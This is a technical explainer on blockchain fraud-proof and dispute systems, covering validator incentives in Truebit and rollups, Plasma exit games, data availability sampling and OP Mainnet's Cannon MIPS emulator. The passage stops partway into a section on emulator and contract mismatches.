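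CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* traces the loss to an integer overflow, which had nothing to do with the verification game. In an integer overflow, a number grows too large for its storage and wraps around to a small one. The attacker used this to make the contract price new tokens at zero, then exchanged the tokens for the reserve. The contract was about five years old and written in a version of Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, that did not check for overflows automatically.

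### The same dilemma in rollups

Rollups use the same kind of dispute as Truebit but generally do not pay for routine checking. The two largest optimistic rollups, Base and Arbitrum, let anyone act as a *validator*, who checks claims and may post or dispute them. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that validators typically earn nothing for this work while every claim is correct.

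Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, extend the calculation above to a proposer and a checker who both have money at stake. Checking costs *C*. A proposer who cheats loses a bond *R* to the checker if caught, and otherwise steals *U*, which may be everything in the rollup. The checker loses a stake *L* if a false claim gets through. In equilibrium, the proposer cheats with probability *C*/(*R* + *L*), and the checker checks with probability *U*/(*R* + *U*).

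Mamageishvili and Felten use a checking cost of $1, a bond of $1 million, a checker's stake of $100,000 and a rollup worth $1 billion. With these values, the checker checks 99.9% of claims, and the proposer cheats about once in 1.1 million claims. A false claim gets through about once in 1.1 billion claims, so the expected loss is about 91 cents per claim, slightly less than the cost of checking it.

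Raising the bond to $10 million slightly increases the chance that a false claim gets through. The proposer cheats about a tenth as often, but the checker skips ten times as many claims, 1% instead of 0.1%.

Adding checkers leads to more cheating in this model, because checkers who find the same false claim share the bond. With twelve checkers, each checks only 44% of claims. The chance that at least one checks a given claim is still 99.9%, but the proposer cheats almost six times as often. Some spare checkers are useful, though, in case others go offline.

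Nobody can learn from experience whether proposers cheat once in a million claims or once in ten million, so these figures show the direction of the incentives but are poor forecasts. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to do better, since some validators are altruistic or care about their reputation.

They also note that the checker would always check if false claims appeared slightly more often than *C*/(*R* + *L*). No rational proposer would keep posting false claims that often, since it would lose its bond every time. The rollup's designers could post false claims themselves, which amounts to Truebit's forced error. In a rollup, however, every false claim delays confirmation for the users waiting on it.

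### Testing whether validators are paying attention

An *attention test* makes validators show that they have computed the result, without requiring anyone to plant a false one. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, the proposer posts a puzzle before revealing its claimed result. Each validator combines the puzzle with its private key and the result it has computed, hashes the combination, and must post a short response if the hash falls below a threshold. A validator that has not computed the result cannot tell whether it has to respond. The proposer can compute the same hash, so it can report a validator that should have responded and didn't.

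A validator that skips the work saves *C* but risks its stake whenever a response is due. If checking costs $1 and the stake is $10,000, checking every claim is the best choice even if nobody ever cheats, provided that a response is due more than once in 10,000 claims and the payment for responding covers the cost of posting. The rollup still has to pay validators enough on average to make taking part worthwhile.

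*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes a simpler *Randomized Attention Test*. When a proposer posts a state commitment, the rollup's contract occasionally picks one validator at random. The commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, and the validator must submit the two hashes directly beneath it before a deadline. The contract hashes the pair and compares the result with the root. A validator that misses the deadline pays a penalty. If the hashes don't match, the proposer or the validator has the wrong state, and a dispute begins.

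Staying attentive pays if its cost per claim is no more than the penalty times the chance of being picked. Lee assumes that a validator costs $600 a month to run and that proposers post a claim every ten minutes, which comes to 13.9 cents per claim. With ten validators and a penalty of $498, the contract needs to run a test on 0.28% of claims. This is about 0.4 tests a day, so each validator would face one roughly every 25 days.

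Lee's result holds even if a proposer can prevent a test whenever it cheats, because the tests on honest claims are enough to keep validators working. But the contract announces whom it has picked, so a lazy validator could ask someone else for the two hashes. Passing a test also shows only that a validator has the right state, not that it can win a dispute. Lee gives the example of Kroma, a rollup where a misconfigured virtual machine caused trouble in a challenge in 2024.

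Schemes that pay for attention also let an operator run the computation once and collect rewards under many names. Anchuri and colleagues analyze this problem in *One Node, Two Roles*. Suppose running a node costs *c* and each additional name costs *d*. If the total reward does not shrink as names are added, at most 1 + 2*d*/*c* independent operators can take part in an equilibrium where each uses one name. When names are cheap, an existing operator can win more of the reward by adding a name than a newcomer can by setting up a node.

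On Arbitrum One, Arbitrum's main rollup, each additional name costs an operator an estimated 91 cents an hour under a scheme called TRACE, which requires a separate proof for each name that the operator has the record of the computation. At that cost, TRACE supports only two independent operators. Making the record sixteen times longer raises the limit to 29, but gives every operator extra work that serves no other purpose. Reducing the total reward once the number of names passes a target supports 30 operators at the original cost. Truebit's shrinking jackpot works in a similar way.

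### When the reward goes to the wrong challenger

A validator that finds a false claim may still not receive the bounty. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask whether any division of the cheat's bond can both reward honest challengers and punish the cheat.

In their model, a proposer with a bond *D* makes a false claim, and fewer than half of the *N* challengers secretly work with the proposer. The contract pays a share of the bond to the winning challengers and burns the rest. A challenger has one cost for finding the error and another for carrying the dispute through. Lee and colleagues want every honest challenger to at least break even on average, and the proposer and its accomplices to lose at least a set fraction of the bond.

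Many systems reward only one challenger. Who gets the money then depends on whose transaction comes first, and so on who controls the order of transactions:

- **The proposer controls the order.** It sells first place by auction, and an accomplice can outbid everyone because the payment goes back to the proposer. Honest challengers always lose the cost of finding the error.
- **An independent block builder controls the order.** The builder assembles blocks and sells places in them. By the time of the auction, challengers have already paid to find the error, so they will bid almost the whole reward, minus the cost of the dispute. The winner has too little left to cover the cost of finding the error.
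- **The order is random.** Each challenger wins with probability 1/*N*, so the reward must cover *N* times the cost of finding the error, plus the cost of one dispute. With a bond of $10,000, a search cost of $100 and a dispute cost of $900, this works for at most 91 challengers.

In all these cases the contract still rejects the false claim. The attack does harm later, because honest challengers who have lost money stop checking, and the proposer can recover part of its bond through an accomplice and try again cheaply.

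Lee and colleagues propose rewarding every valid challenge that arrives in time. Being first is then worth almost nothing, so there is little to gain from controlling the order of challenges. The proposer's accomplices can still claim a share of the bond, so the contract burns part of it. Suppose the bond is $10,000, each challenge costs $1,000 in total, and two of five challengers are accomplices. If the contract burns half the bond, each challenger gets $1,000 and breaks even. The accomplices recover $2,000, so the proposer's side loses $8,000, before counting the cost of its own challenges.

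Lee and colleagues call this solution *scale-free* because the bond they require depends on the number of accomplices, not the total number of challengers. This holds only up to a limit, since a bond split equally among *N* challengers covers their costs only if it is at least *N* times the cost of a challenge. In the example, the same bond can support up to ten challengers if the contract burns less of it, but with eleven, each would lose money even if the contract burned nothing. Rewarding everyone removes the advantage of controlling the order, but larger bonds are still needed as more challengers join.

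The model treats a dispute as a single move, but real disputes take many rounds over several days, and a proposer is unlikely to control every block in that time. The model also requires every honest challenger to break even, although one is enough for security. But Lee and colleagues expect order to matter more as rollups start settling disputes with a single cryptographic proof. A cheating proposer knows in advance which claim will be false, so it can prepare the proof against itself before anyone else starts.

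### Paying two servers to agree

Truebit and the rollups pay checkers mainly for finding errors. *Outsourcing Computation* proposes the *Minimal Refereed Mechanism*, which pays two servers for every job. Both run the program and privately commit to the result and to a Merkle tree of the whole computation. If their reports match, each receives the cost of the work plus a small margin. If they differ, a referee finds the error, pays the winner a much larger amount and pays the loser nothing.

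Suppose the work costs $100, the margin is $5, and answering the referee's questions costs almost nothing. Each server earns $105 if their reports match, and the winner of a dispute gets $210. Two lazy servers could agree on a made-up answer and keep $105 each. But a server that breaks the agreement and does the work makes $110 after paying for the work, so the agreement is unstable. *Outsourcing Computation* proves that both servers compute honestly in every equilibrium, without forced errors or an assumption that either is honest by nature.

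It also criticizes Truebit, arguing that in equilibrium participants should skip the work and report at random with a small probability. This is the *c*/*B* result again, but the paper's description of Truebit leaves out forced errors, which Teutsch and Reitwießner added to prevent this behavior.

The mechanism has weaknesses on a blockchain. It requires payment for at least two full computations per job, although a client with many jobs can send most of them to a single server. It also assumes that the servers are separate parties who cannot make a binding agreement to share their payments later. But one owner could run both servers, and Teutsch and Reitwießner warn that cartel members who distrust each other can enforce their agreement with a smart contract.

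### Checking to protect one's own money

Some people have a reason to check even if nobody pays them. An exchange that holds $100 million in a rollup could lose all of it to a false claim. Teutsch and Reitwießner accept this argument for high-stakes jobs, where they expect interested parties to check regardless of the jackpot's size. Many companies in the exchange's position also need to run a node for their own business, so checking adds little to their costs.

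The argument is weaker for small depositors. Lee estimates that an Arbitrum node costs about $220 a month, or $2,640 a year, which is more than a quarter of a $10,000 deposit. A rollup with many users may therefore still depend on a few large ones to check results. Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that some people may also come too late to check a result, because a contract may use it on their behalf after the time for challenges has run out.

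The original calculation also applies to large holders, with the money they could lose in place of the bounty. If a check costs $1 and $100 million is at stake, checking pays as long as more than one claim in 100 million is false. But a holder has less reason to check the more it trusts others to do so. If it believes that someone else will catch 99% of false claims, the threshold rises to one in a million.

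## Plasma: exit games and the problem of withheld data

Nobody can dispute a result without the input it came from. Truebit's task givers post their programs publicly, so verifiers can always rerun them. Plasma, a design for cheap payments on top of Ethereum, lacks that guarantee. Its operator keeps the transactions off layer 1 and posts only a hash of them, which saves nearly all the cost but leaves users dependent on the operator for their data.

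In *Plasma*, Poon and Buterin (2017) expected almost all of Truebit's work on fraud proofs to apply to their design. They saw from the start that withheld data would be the main difficulty, and gave users a way to withdraw their money and exit.

### One hash per block

In a Plasma chain, a contract on layer 1 holds everyone's deposits. The operator collects payments into a block, arranges them in a Merkle tree and posts the root to the contract. The operator sends the block itself to users over the internet. In the simplest version, a tree holds up to 65,536 transactions, and layer 1 stores one 32-byte root for all of them.

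In Poon and Buterin's design, anyone who has a block can prove that a transaction in it is invalid. The contract then cancels the block and takes the operator's bond. They also imagined Plasma chains built on other Plasma chains, with disputes moving up towards Ethereum as cases move from lower to higher courts.

The chain records money as *unspent outputs*, as in Bitcoin. An output is a sum with one owner, who can spend it only once and only in full. Someone with an output of 2 ETH who wants to pay 1 ETH spends the old output and creates two new ones, one for the recipient and one as change. This makes ownership easy to dispute, because a single later transaction can show that an output has already been spent.

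To withdraw, a user starts an *exit*, which is a claim on layer 1 to own a particular output, backed by a bond. Others have a set time to show that the claim is false. The contract has no record of the balances on the chain. It processes each claim separately and pays if nobody refutes it.

### Minimal Viable Plasma

Buterin's *Minimal Viable Plasma* (2018) reduces Plasma to a short specification. The contract keeps a list of Merkle roots and a queue of pending exits. To withdraw an output, a user must post the transaction that created it and that transaction's Merkle path.

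Suppose Alice deposits 2 ETH, pays Bob 1 ETH and then tries to exit with the original 2 ETH. Her Merkle path is valid because the deposit happened. To challenge the exit, Bob submits the later transaction in which she spent the deposit and its Merkle path, and the contract cancels the exit.

Bob also needs a second signature from Alice, confirming the payment after it appears in a block. The payment doesn't count until she signs. This protects Alice if the block is withheld, because she can refuse to sign and exit with the old output. Jones and Fichter's *More Viable Plasma* later removed this step, but its exit game can take two rounds of challenge and response.

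An operator who invents money is harder to stop. Suppose the contract holds 1,000 ETH, and in block 501 the operator creates an unbacked output of 1,000 ETH for itself, then withholds the block. Users cannot prove the forgery because they have never seen it. The operator has to reveal one transaction to exit, but that transaction will look ordinary if the forgery happened in an earlier one.

*Minimal Viable Plasma* deals with this by paying exits for the oldest outputs first. Other users' outputs all date from block 500 or earlier, so the contract will be empty by the operator's turn if they all exit promptly. If the owners of 300 ETH don't notice in time, the operator gets their money.

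The contract waits 14 days before it pays an exit. An output more than seven days old is queued as if it were about seven days old, so that there is time to challenge even a claim on a very old output. Users must check the chain at least once every seven days and exit immediately if a block is invalid or missing.

### Plasma Cash

Buterin's *Plasma Cash* (2018), developed with Karl Floersch, removes the need for every user to watch the whole chain. Each deposit becomes a coin that has its own serial number and that nobody can split or merge. Each coin has a fixed place in every block's Merkle tree, and that place is empty unless the coin moves in that block, in which case it holds the transaction. A short Merkle path can therefore prove that a coin did not move in a given block, and no block can contain two transactions for the same coin.

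To exit, an owner posts the last two transactions in the coin's history. There are three ways to challenge:

| What is wrong with the exit | What the challenger posts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The person exiting has already spent the coin | The transaction that spent it | The contract cancels the exit |
| The previous owner had already given the coin to someone else | The earlier transaction | The contract cancels the exit |
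| The coin's history contains a forgery further back | An older transaction that made the challenger the owner | The exit fails unless the other side shows that the challenger later spent the coin |

Konstantopoulos (2019), in *Plasma Cash*, works through a theft of the last kind, shown here with illustrative block numbers. Alice deposits 5 ETH in block 1, receives coin 7 and does not spend it. The operator, conspiring with Bob, Charlie and Dylan, includes a transfer from Alice to Bob in block 10 that Alice never signed. Bob passes the coin to Charlie in block 11, and Charlie passes it to Dylan in block 12, both with proper signatures.

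Dylan now exits with the transactions from blocks 11 and 12. Both are in the tree, Charlie did sign the coin over to Dylan, and the contract doesn't check earlier transactions. Alice sees that someone is withdrawing coin 7. She posts her deposit from block 1, with a bond, and claims that she still owns the coin. Dylan can defeat her claim only with a transaction in which Alice signed the coin away. No such transaction exists, so the exit fails when the challenge period ends.

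Dylan gets a chance to answer because Alice might be the thief. If she had sold the coin to Dylan's supplier a year earlier, her deposit would still be genuine, and she could use it to block every later owner from withdrawing if they had no right to reply. Dylan could defeat her challenge by showing that she had signed the coin away, and she would lose her bond.

Alice needed only her own coin's records, and she did not have to leave when the operator turned dishonest, but she had to check layer 1 at least once during the challenge period. The scheme requires a lot of record-keeping because a buyer must check a coin against every block since its deposit, including blocks in which it did not move. Konstantopoulos estimates that on a chain with 65,536 coins and a block every 15 seconds, the proofs for one coin exceed 1 GB after a year.

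The coins are also awkward to spend. Someone with a 10 ETH coin cannot pay 7 ETH unless somebody has the right change. Making all coins small solves this but leaves users with many of them, and each usually needs its own exit.

Withholding data can still harm users in Plasma Cash. Konstantopoulos describes an operator who includes Alice's payment to Bob in a block but hides the proof. Alice cannot tell whether the payment went through, so she exits to be safe. The operator then reveals the transaction, shows that she had already spent the coin, and takes her bond.

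### What a mass exit asks of layer 1

On a chain like Minimal Viable Plasma, one missing block forces every user to exit, including those who would otherwise have stayed for years. Whether they can all exit depends on layer 1's capacity.

Ethereum measures the work a transaction causes in *gas* and limits the gas in each block. A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 gas. An exit involves a Merkle path, several signatures and a new entry in a sorted queue, so 100,000 is a reasonable guess. In 2018, a block held about 8 million gas and a new one appeared roughly every 15 seconds. Ethereum could therefore process about 80 exits per block, or 3.2 million in seven days if nobody used it for anything else. If a Plasma chain had ten million users, about two thirds of them could not have exited in that time.

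Ethereum's gas limit has since grown, reaching 60 million in late 2025. With a block every 12 seconds, the same week now has room for about 30 million exits, but they would still have to outbid all other traffic. One participant in the discussion below *Minimal Viable Plasma* guessed that a rush could raise the fee for an exit from $1 to $10, so that anyone with less than $10 on the chain would lose it. A reply called this the fundamental flaw of all such systems and thought it would limit them to perhaps 100 to 1,000 times the capacity of layer 1.

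*Lower Bounds for Off-Chain Protocols* (Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker could also wait until Ethereum is already congested, or attack several Plasma chains at once. Giving users more time to react helps, but also delays honest withdrawals.

Poon and Buterin hoped to let many users exit at once while putting little data on layer 1. In their plan, an organizer collects signatures from everyone who wants to leave and posts a string of bits, with a 1 for each output that is exiting. This takes less than two bits per user, so a million users would need at most 250 kB. The organizer puts up a very large bond in case the string is wrong. But the users have to find an organizer, sign, download everyone else's signatures and sign again while the operator is trying to steal their funds.

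### Why nobody can prove that data was withheld

It seems that the contract should simply punish an operator who hides a block. The trouble is that it has no way of knowing.

Suppose the operator posts a block's hash at noon. At 12:05 Bob complains to the contract that the block never arrived. At 12:10 anyone can download the block from the operator's website. The operator may have held it back until Bob complained, or it may have been there all along and Bob is lying. Someone who tried the website at 12:05 knows which is true but cannot convince anyone else, because a failed download leaves no evidence. The contract cannot visit websites and receives only the messages that people send it.

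Dziembowski and colleagues formalize this point by comparing an operator who follows the protocol but ignores a group of users with a group of users who follow the protocol but ignore the operator. The messages that reach the contract have the same probability distribution in both cases, so any rule that fines the guilty operator in the first case also fines an innocent operator in the second.

The contract could require the operator to answer a complaint by posting the whole block on layer 1, but somebody has to pay for the space. If the operator pays, Bob can ruin it with false complaints, while if Bob pays, the operator can withhold every block and make him buy each one. In a bisection game, the referee can run the disputed step to see who was wrong, but a dispute over withheld data has no step to run.

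### A limit on every Plasma design

By 2020, developers had spent three years looking for a version of Plasma that had the divisible money of Minimal Viable Plasma and avoided mass exits as Plasma Cash did. Dziembowski and colleagues proved that no such version exists. Their result covers any secure Plasma system with *n* users and an operator who puts up no money. With a probability of roughly 1/16 or more, an attacker can either force users who did not want to leave to send the contract more than (*n* − 5)/4 bits in total, or make a single user's exit at least that long. In both cases, the contract cannot identify who is to blame.

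The proof is a counting argument. Each user starts with one coin. A randomly chosen group pays all its coins to one user, Ursula, while the operator cuts off everyone outside the group. Ursula withdraws everything she has. The members of the group then try to use their old records to withdraw the coins they have already spent. A secure contract must refuse them and still pay the people outside the group, who still own their coins.

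To do that, the contract must have enough information to identify the group's members. The group was random, so this takes about one bit per user, all of which must have reached the contract in somebody's messages. The proof sorts the messages into four batches, at least one of which must contain at least a quarter of that information. If that is the batch Ursula sent to withdraw, exits are large. Otherwise, people who never asked to leave had to send a lot of data.

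The bound is small in absolute terms. For a million users it is about 250,000 bits, or 31 kB, and Poon and Buterin's string of bits is only a few times longer. The theorem shows that the size of mass exits must grow in proportion to the number of users unless the size of single exits does, but not that mass exits have to be ruinous. Better cryptography cannot avoid this tradeoff, because the proof makes no assumption about what is hard to compute.

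The bound shrinks if the operator locks up a fraction γ of all deposits to compensate users, and it disappears when γ reaches about 1/log₂ *n*, or 5% of deposits for a million users. Dziembowski and colleagues consider collateral on this scale impractical for most uses. The theorem would not apply to an operator who provided it, but that doesn't show that a working design exists.

### Contracts that nobody owns

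Exit games are easier to design for payments than for many other applications, because they need each item to have an owner who will defend it. Much of what people use on Ethereum has no such owner. *Exit games for EVM validiums* (Buterin, 2023) gives the example of a liquidity pool on Uniswap, an exchange that runs as a smart contract. Many people have put money into the pool, traders change its contents every few seconds, and no one person can exit with it.

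An unspent output also stays unchanged until its owner signs a transaction spending it, so the owner always knows its latest state. A smart contract's state can change when someone else calls it, so a user who misses one block may no longer know what they own.

Ether in an account can come from anywhere in the previous block, so its validity may depend on every other account. Buterin notes that, in the extreme case, a user exiting a Plasma chain that ran ordinary Ethereum contracts would have to publish the chain's entire state on layer 1, which would cost many millions of dollars in gas.

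### Publishing everything

Rollups gave up the large saving that Plasma made by keeping transaction data off layer 1. They post the transactions there in compressed form, and the contract accepts claims only about data that has already been posted. An operator can therefore no longer withhold the input, though it can still post a false result.

This removes the need for a mass exit. Anyone can download the data and work out the correct state, so one honest challenger can defend all the users, including those who are offline or have only a few dollars. This works just as well for a liquidity pool, because the challenger is disputing a computation and doesn't have to own anything in the pool. That is largely why development moved from Plasma to rollups from about 2019.

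Rollup capacity is now limited by how many bytes layer 1 can carry. Rollups originally put their data in ordinary transactions, which Ethereum's nodes keep indefinitely. In March 2024 Ethereum introduced *blobs*, packets of 128 KiB that are much cheaper because nodes may delete them after a while. Contracts cannot read a blob, but they can read a short commitment to it, which a party to a dispute can use to prove any single piece of the contents.

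In January 2026 Ethereum raised its target to 14 blobs per block. This is about 153 kB per second, enough for about 1,500 simple transfers per second across all rollups if each transfer takes 100 bytes. A Plasma chain would need 32 bytes per block, regardless of the block's size.

Nodes must keep blobs for 4,096 epochs of 6.4 minutes each, or about 18 days. A seven-day challenge window leaves 11 days to spare for disputes that begin on its last day, which can continue well after it closes. A challenger who already has the rollup's state only needs to download each new blob within those 18 days. One who arrives a month later must get the older data, or a copy of the state, from somebody who saved it. The challenger doesn't have to trust that person, because the commitments on layer 1 expose any alteration, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that anyone has saved a copy.

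### Checking that data is there without downloading it

If every layer 1 node had to download all the blob data, adding more blobs would mean that only nodes with fast connections could take part. Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin had already worked out, in *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (2018), how a node can become confident that a block's data is available after downloading a small part of it.

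Checking a few random pieces of the data isn't enough by itself, because a forger needs to hide only the few bytes that contain the bad transaction, and a handful of samples would almost certainly miss them. Adding redundancy fixes this, because the forger then has to hide a large share of the data to hide any of it.

*Erasure coding* does this with polynomials. For example, the straight line through the numbers 3 and 5 continues with 7 and 9. If a block producer publishes all four numbers, any two are enough to reconstruct the line and the other two. In general, a polynomial of degree less than *k* extends *k* pieces of data to 2*k* pieces. Any *k* of these are enough to recover everything, so a block producer who wants to hide even one piece must withhold more than half of them.

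But a dishonest producer could commit to an extension that doesn't lie on the polynomial, so the pieces match no original data. To prove this, an honest node would have to send everyone a whole block of data. Al-Bassam and colleagues therefore arrange the data in a square of *k* by *k* pieces and extend each row and column, which gives a square of 2*k* by 2*k*. A node can then detect a false extension within a single row or column and prove it with *k* pieces. If *k* is 64, the proof contains 64 pieces instead of 4,096.

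The square also changes how much an attacker must hide. To withhold one piece, the attacker must hide at least *k* + 1 pieces in its row, or others could reconstruct it from the rest of the row. Each of those hidden pieces is in a different column, and for the same reason at least *k* + 1 pieces in each of those columns must be hidden too. The attacker must therefore hide at least (*k* + 1)² of the 4*k*² pieces. For *k* = 64 this is 4,225 of 16,384, or 25.8%, and the share approaches a quarter as the square grows.

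A random sample therefore finds a piece that is present with a probability of at most about 0.75. The chance that 15 samples all do so, and the node wrongly accepts the block, is 0.75¹⁵, or 1.3%. The odds fall quickly with more samples:

| Samples | Attacker hides a quarter (square) | Attacker hides half (single row) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.7% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 1.3% | 0.003% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 1 in a billion |

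Each sample is more likely to detect withheld data in the single row than in the square, so the square's short proofs come with a need for more samples. Nodes don't sample the same piece twice, so the true odds are slightly better than these.

Those figures apply to a single node whose requests the attacker cannot anticipate. An attacker who answers requests as they arrive can give the first nodes every piece they ask for, then stop just before enough pieces are public to rebuild the block. Al-Bassam and colleagues suggest sending each request anonymously and in random order, so that the attacker cannot choose which nodes to satisfy. The network also needs enough honest nodes to recover any block. With *k* = 64 and 15 samples each, about 1,500 would together collect enough pieces, provided they pass on what they receive.

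With sampling, each node tries to download pieces of the block itself and rejects the block if one is missing. This works where complaints to a contract fail because no node has to convince anyone else that data is missing.

Ethereum activated a version of this, PeerDAS, on 3 December 2025. It extends each blob along a single row and cuts the rows into 128 columns, any 64 of which recover all the blobs. An ordinary node downloads at least eight columns, which equal an eighth of the original data in size. An attacker has to hide 65 columns to prevent recovery, and the chance that eight random columns include none of them is about 0.27%. A node's columns follow from its public identifier, so an attacker could deceive a few chosen nodes, but not most of the network.

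PeerDAS needs only single rows because Ethereum's commitments to blobs are built from polynomials. A node can check directly that a piece lies on the right polynomial, so no one has to prove afterwards that an extension was false. Al-Bassam and colleagues had suggested that short proofs of correct encoding might replace their square.

### Committees that vouch for the data

Posting data to layer 1 is still too expensive for some chains. Like Plasma, they post only a hash, but they add signatures from a *data availability committee*, whose members promise that they have the data and will provide it on request. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (Capretto, Ceresa et al., 2025) calls such a chain an *optimium* if it relies on fraud proofs, as Arbitrum Nova does, and a *validium* if it relies on validity proofs. In current optimiums, the signatures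 are supposed to show that at least one honest member has the data. Some optimiums post the data to layer 1 if too few members sign in time.

If the whole committee is dishonest, users of an optimium can lose their money to theft, because the operator can post a false state and no challenger has the data to dispute it. On a validium, the validity proof rules out a false state, but the committee can still freeze users' money and perhaps demand a ransom for it, because users who don't have the current state cannot produce the Merkle paths they need to withdraw.

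Capretto and colleagues propose using refereed games on layer 1 to check the committee. Members post stakes, and anyone may challenge a batch as incorrect or unavailable. If the challenge succeeds, the members who signed lose their stakes and the contract discards the batch. The researchers proved in Lean 4, a proof-checking language, that one honest participant can keep bad batches out even if every committee member is corrupt. This does not contradict the argument about Bob and the operator, because the game takes place on layer 1, where everybody can see who failed to answer. However, the honest participant must be able to pay the game's fees.

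### The case for bringing Plasma back

*Exit games for EVM validiums* argues that validity proofs have made Plasma worth reconsidering. If the operator must prove every block valid, it cannot create 1,000 ETH from nothing, and users no longer have to withdraw before a forger does. The operator can still withhold blocks, leaving users unable to see the current state of the chain. Users can then withdraw the last output they know to be theirs, and a challenger can stop them only by showing that they have spent it. According to ForkLog's summary, withdrawals from the latest state could be practically instant when the operator and the owner are both honest.

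For chains that run ordinary Ethereum contracts, Buterin suggests that the operator maintain a graph of unspent outputs for ether and other tokens alongside the contracts' state, with a validity proof that the two agree. A user could then exit with their tokens as on a payments chain. Buterin acknowledges that such schemes cannot fully protect everyone, and a liquidity pool still has no owner who could exit with its funds.

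The lower bound also holds for systems with validity proofs, so a revived Plasma must still have either large exits or attacks in which many users have to act at once. Buterin's proposal is more persuasive as an improvement on validiums than as a rival to rollups. A validium's users cannot withdraw if the committee stops providing data, whereas an exit game would at least let them recover the coins whose history they had kept.

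## OP Mainnet: disputes reduced to one machine instruction

Publishing the data lets anyone recompute a rollup's state, but the layer 1 contract still has to run the one disputed step itself. That step was a single addition in the sum-of-squares example, but in a rollup it must be one step of a machine that can run a whole blockchain.

The definition of this machine must give the result of every possible step, because a dishonest player can partly choose the step where the dispute ends. It must also be short enough to write into a smart contract. As in any bisection game, the machine must run identically on every computer, whatever the processor or operating system.

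OP Mainnet, the main network of the Optimism project, uses a machine called *Cannon*. The network opened its disputes to everyone in 2024, suspended them for a time that year after audits found vulnerabilities, and has since reopened them.

### Compiling the rollup to MIPS

Cannon emulates a MIPS64 processor, which has a small set of simple instructions, each 32 bits long. It consists of an emulator that runs a complete program on a challenger's own computer and a smart contract, MIPS64.sol, that executes a single instruction on layer 1.

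The program does the work of a rollup node. Base's *Fault Proof*, a version of the specification that Optimism uses, defines it as a pure function of layer 1 data. The program starts from a state that both sides accept, reads the transactions that the rollup published on layer 1, executes them and compares the result with the disputed claim. It exits with code 0 if the claim is correct and 1 if it is false. A crash gives some other code and also counts against the claim, so a bug that crashes the program would block a correct claim rather than let a false one through.

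Optimism's current program, Kona, is written in Rust. Developers compile it to MIPS instructions and load it into the machine's memory, and the dispute contract stores the hash of the resulting initial state. Anyone can rebuild the program from its source code and check that the hash matches. When the rollup's rules change, the developers can replace the program and its hash without rewriting the contract that executes instructions.

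### Supplying outside data

The program needs layer 1 blocks and parts of the rollup's earlier state, far more than fits in its memory at the start, so it requests each piece by its hash. The data that produces a given hash is called its *preimage*, and the component that supplies it is the *preimage oracle*. On a challenger's computer, a helper program fetches the data from an ordinary node. On layer 1, a contract holds any data the disputed instruction needs. Anyone can load data into this contract, because the contract computes the hash itself and stores the data under it.

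The program begins with only a few values specific to the dispute, including the hash of a recent layer 1 block, the agreed state and the disputed one. Each Ethereum block contains the hash of the block before it, so the program can work backwards from that one hash to everything the rollup has published.

Some preimages are too large for one transaction. A player uploads these in 136-byte pieces and states the intermediate result of the hash computation after each piece. Anyone then has 24 hours to challenge a false result, and the contract computes that stage of the hash only if someone does.

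### One instruction on Ethereum

Cannon's memory has 2⁶⁴ bytes of address space, arranged in a Merkle tree with 59 levels and 32-byte leaves. Most of the memory is empty, and the emulator computes the hash of an empty region only once for each size. Optimism packs the tree's root and other values, such as the number of instructions executed so far, into a 188-byte record. The state commitment is a hash of this record.

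At the end of a dispute, a player submits the state before the disputed instruction, and the contracts proceed as follows.

1. Check that the 188-byte record matches a commitment already made in the game.
2. Check the registers of the running thread against the record. They include the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction.
3. Read the instruction at that address, using a first Merkle proof.
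4. If the instruction reads or writes memory, check the affected 32 bytes with a second Merkle proof. If it reads outside data, get the data from the preimage oracle.
5. Execute the instruction, compute the new state commitment and compare it with the one in dispute.

A Merkle proof consists of one leaf and 59 neighbouring hashes, or 1,920 bytes. To check one step of a machine that can address 18 billion gigabytes, the contract needs two such proofs, the record and the thread's registers, which total about 4.4 kB.

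The first byte of every state commitment gives the machine's status: still running, finished with the claim judged valid, finished with the claim judged invalid, or crashed. This prevents a player from disputing a claim while committing to a run of the program that confirms it.

### Removing the differences between computers

An ordinary program picks up many small differences from the computer it runs on. Cannon removes them by giving the program a very limited environment:

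| Source of differences | On an ordinary computer | In Cannon |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The time depends on when the program runs | The time is computed from the number of steps executed |
| Random numbers | The operating system supplies unpredictable bytes | The bytes are computed from the number of steps executed |
| Threads | Several run at once, in an order that varies | One runs at a time, and a switch follows when it waits or has run for 100,000 steps |
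| System calls | The operating system answers requests for files, memory or network access | The machine imitates a few calls, ignores a fixed list of others and stops on the rest |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Processors can differ in rounding and in how they represent invalid results | There are no floating-point registers, so compilers must use integer instructions |

Floating-point arithmetic is easy to avoid here because a blockchain records money in whole units, but this is much harder in neural networks, which run on graphics processors.

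Cannon originally had no threads. According to Base's *Demystifying MTCannon*, Cannon's developers added them to make garbage collection possible, so that a running program could free memory it no longer needed. The original contract also returned 0 for any system call it did not recognize, letting the program continue. The current contract rejects such calls.

Emulation is slow. In one of Base's benchmarks, emulating a block with 20 million gas of signature checks took 27 billion instructions and about 18 minutes. For some slow operations like these, the program can instead get the result from the preimage oracle, and Ethereum computes that result with a built-in function.

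### The machines of Arbitrum and Cartesi

Arbitrum compiles its node software to WebAssembly, the format that Truebit chose, and then translates it into a simplified variant called WAVM. It replaces floating-point instructions with calls to a software library that uses only integers. Nodes normally run the same code compiled for their own processors, which is much faster, and need WAVM only for disputes.

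Cartesi, a project for running ordinary Linux software on rollups, emulates an entire computer with a RISC-V processor. Linux runs inside the machine, so the way it schedules threads and handles system calls is part of the deterministic computation, and programs need fewer changes than they would for Cannon. A full RISC-V computer is too complicated to reproduce conveniently in a contract, so Cartesi compiles its emulator to a small subset of RISC-V instructions, and the contract executes only those. Each step of the large machine takes many steps of the small one, which adds rounds to a dispute.

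### If the emulator and the contract differ

Cannon's emulator and its contract "must behave identically", according to Optimism. Suppose that for one rare instruction the emulator correctly gives 5 but the contract gives 6. A thief proposes a false state for a block in which the program executes this instruction, perhaps because the thief sent a transaction that triggers it.

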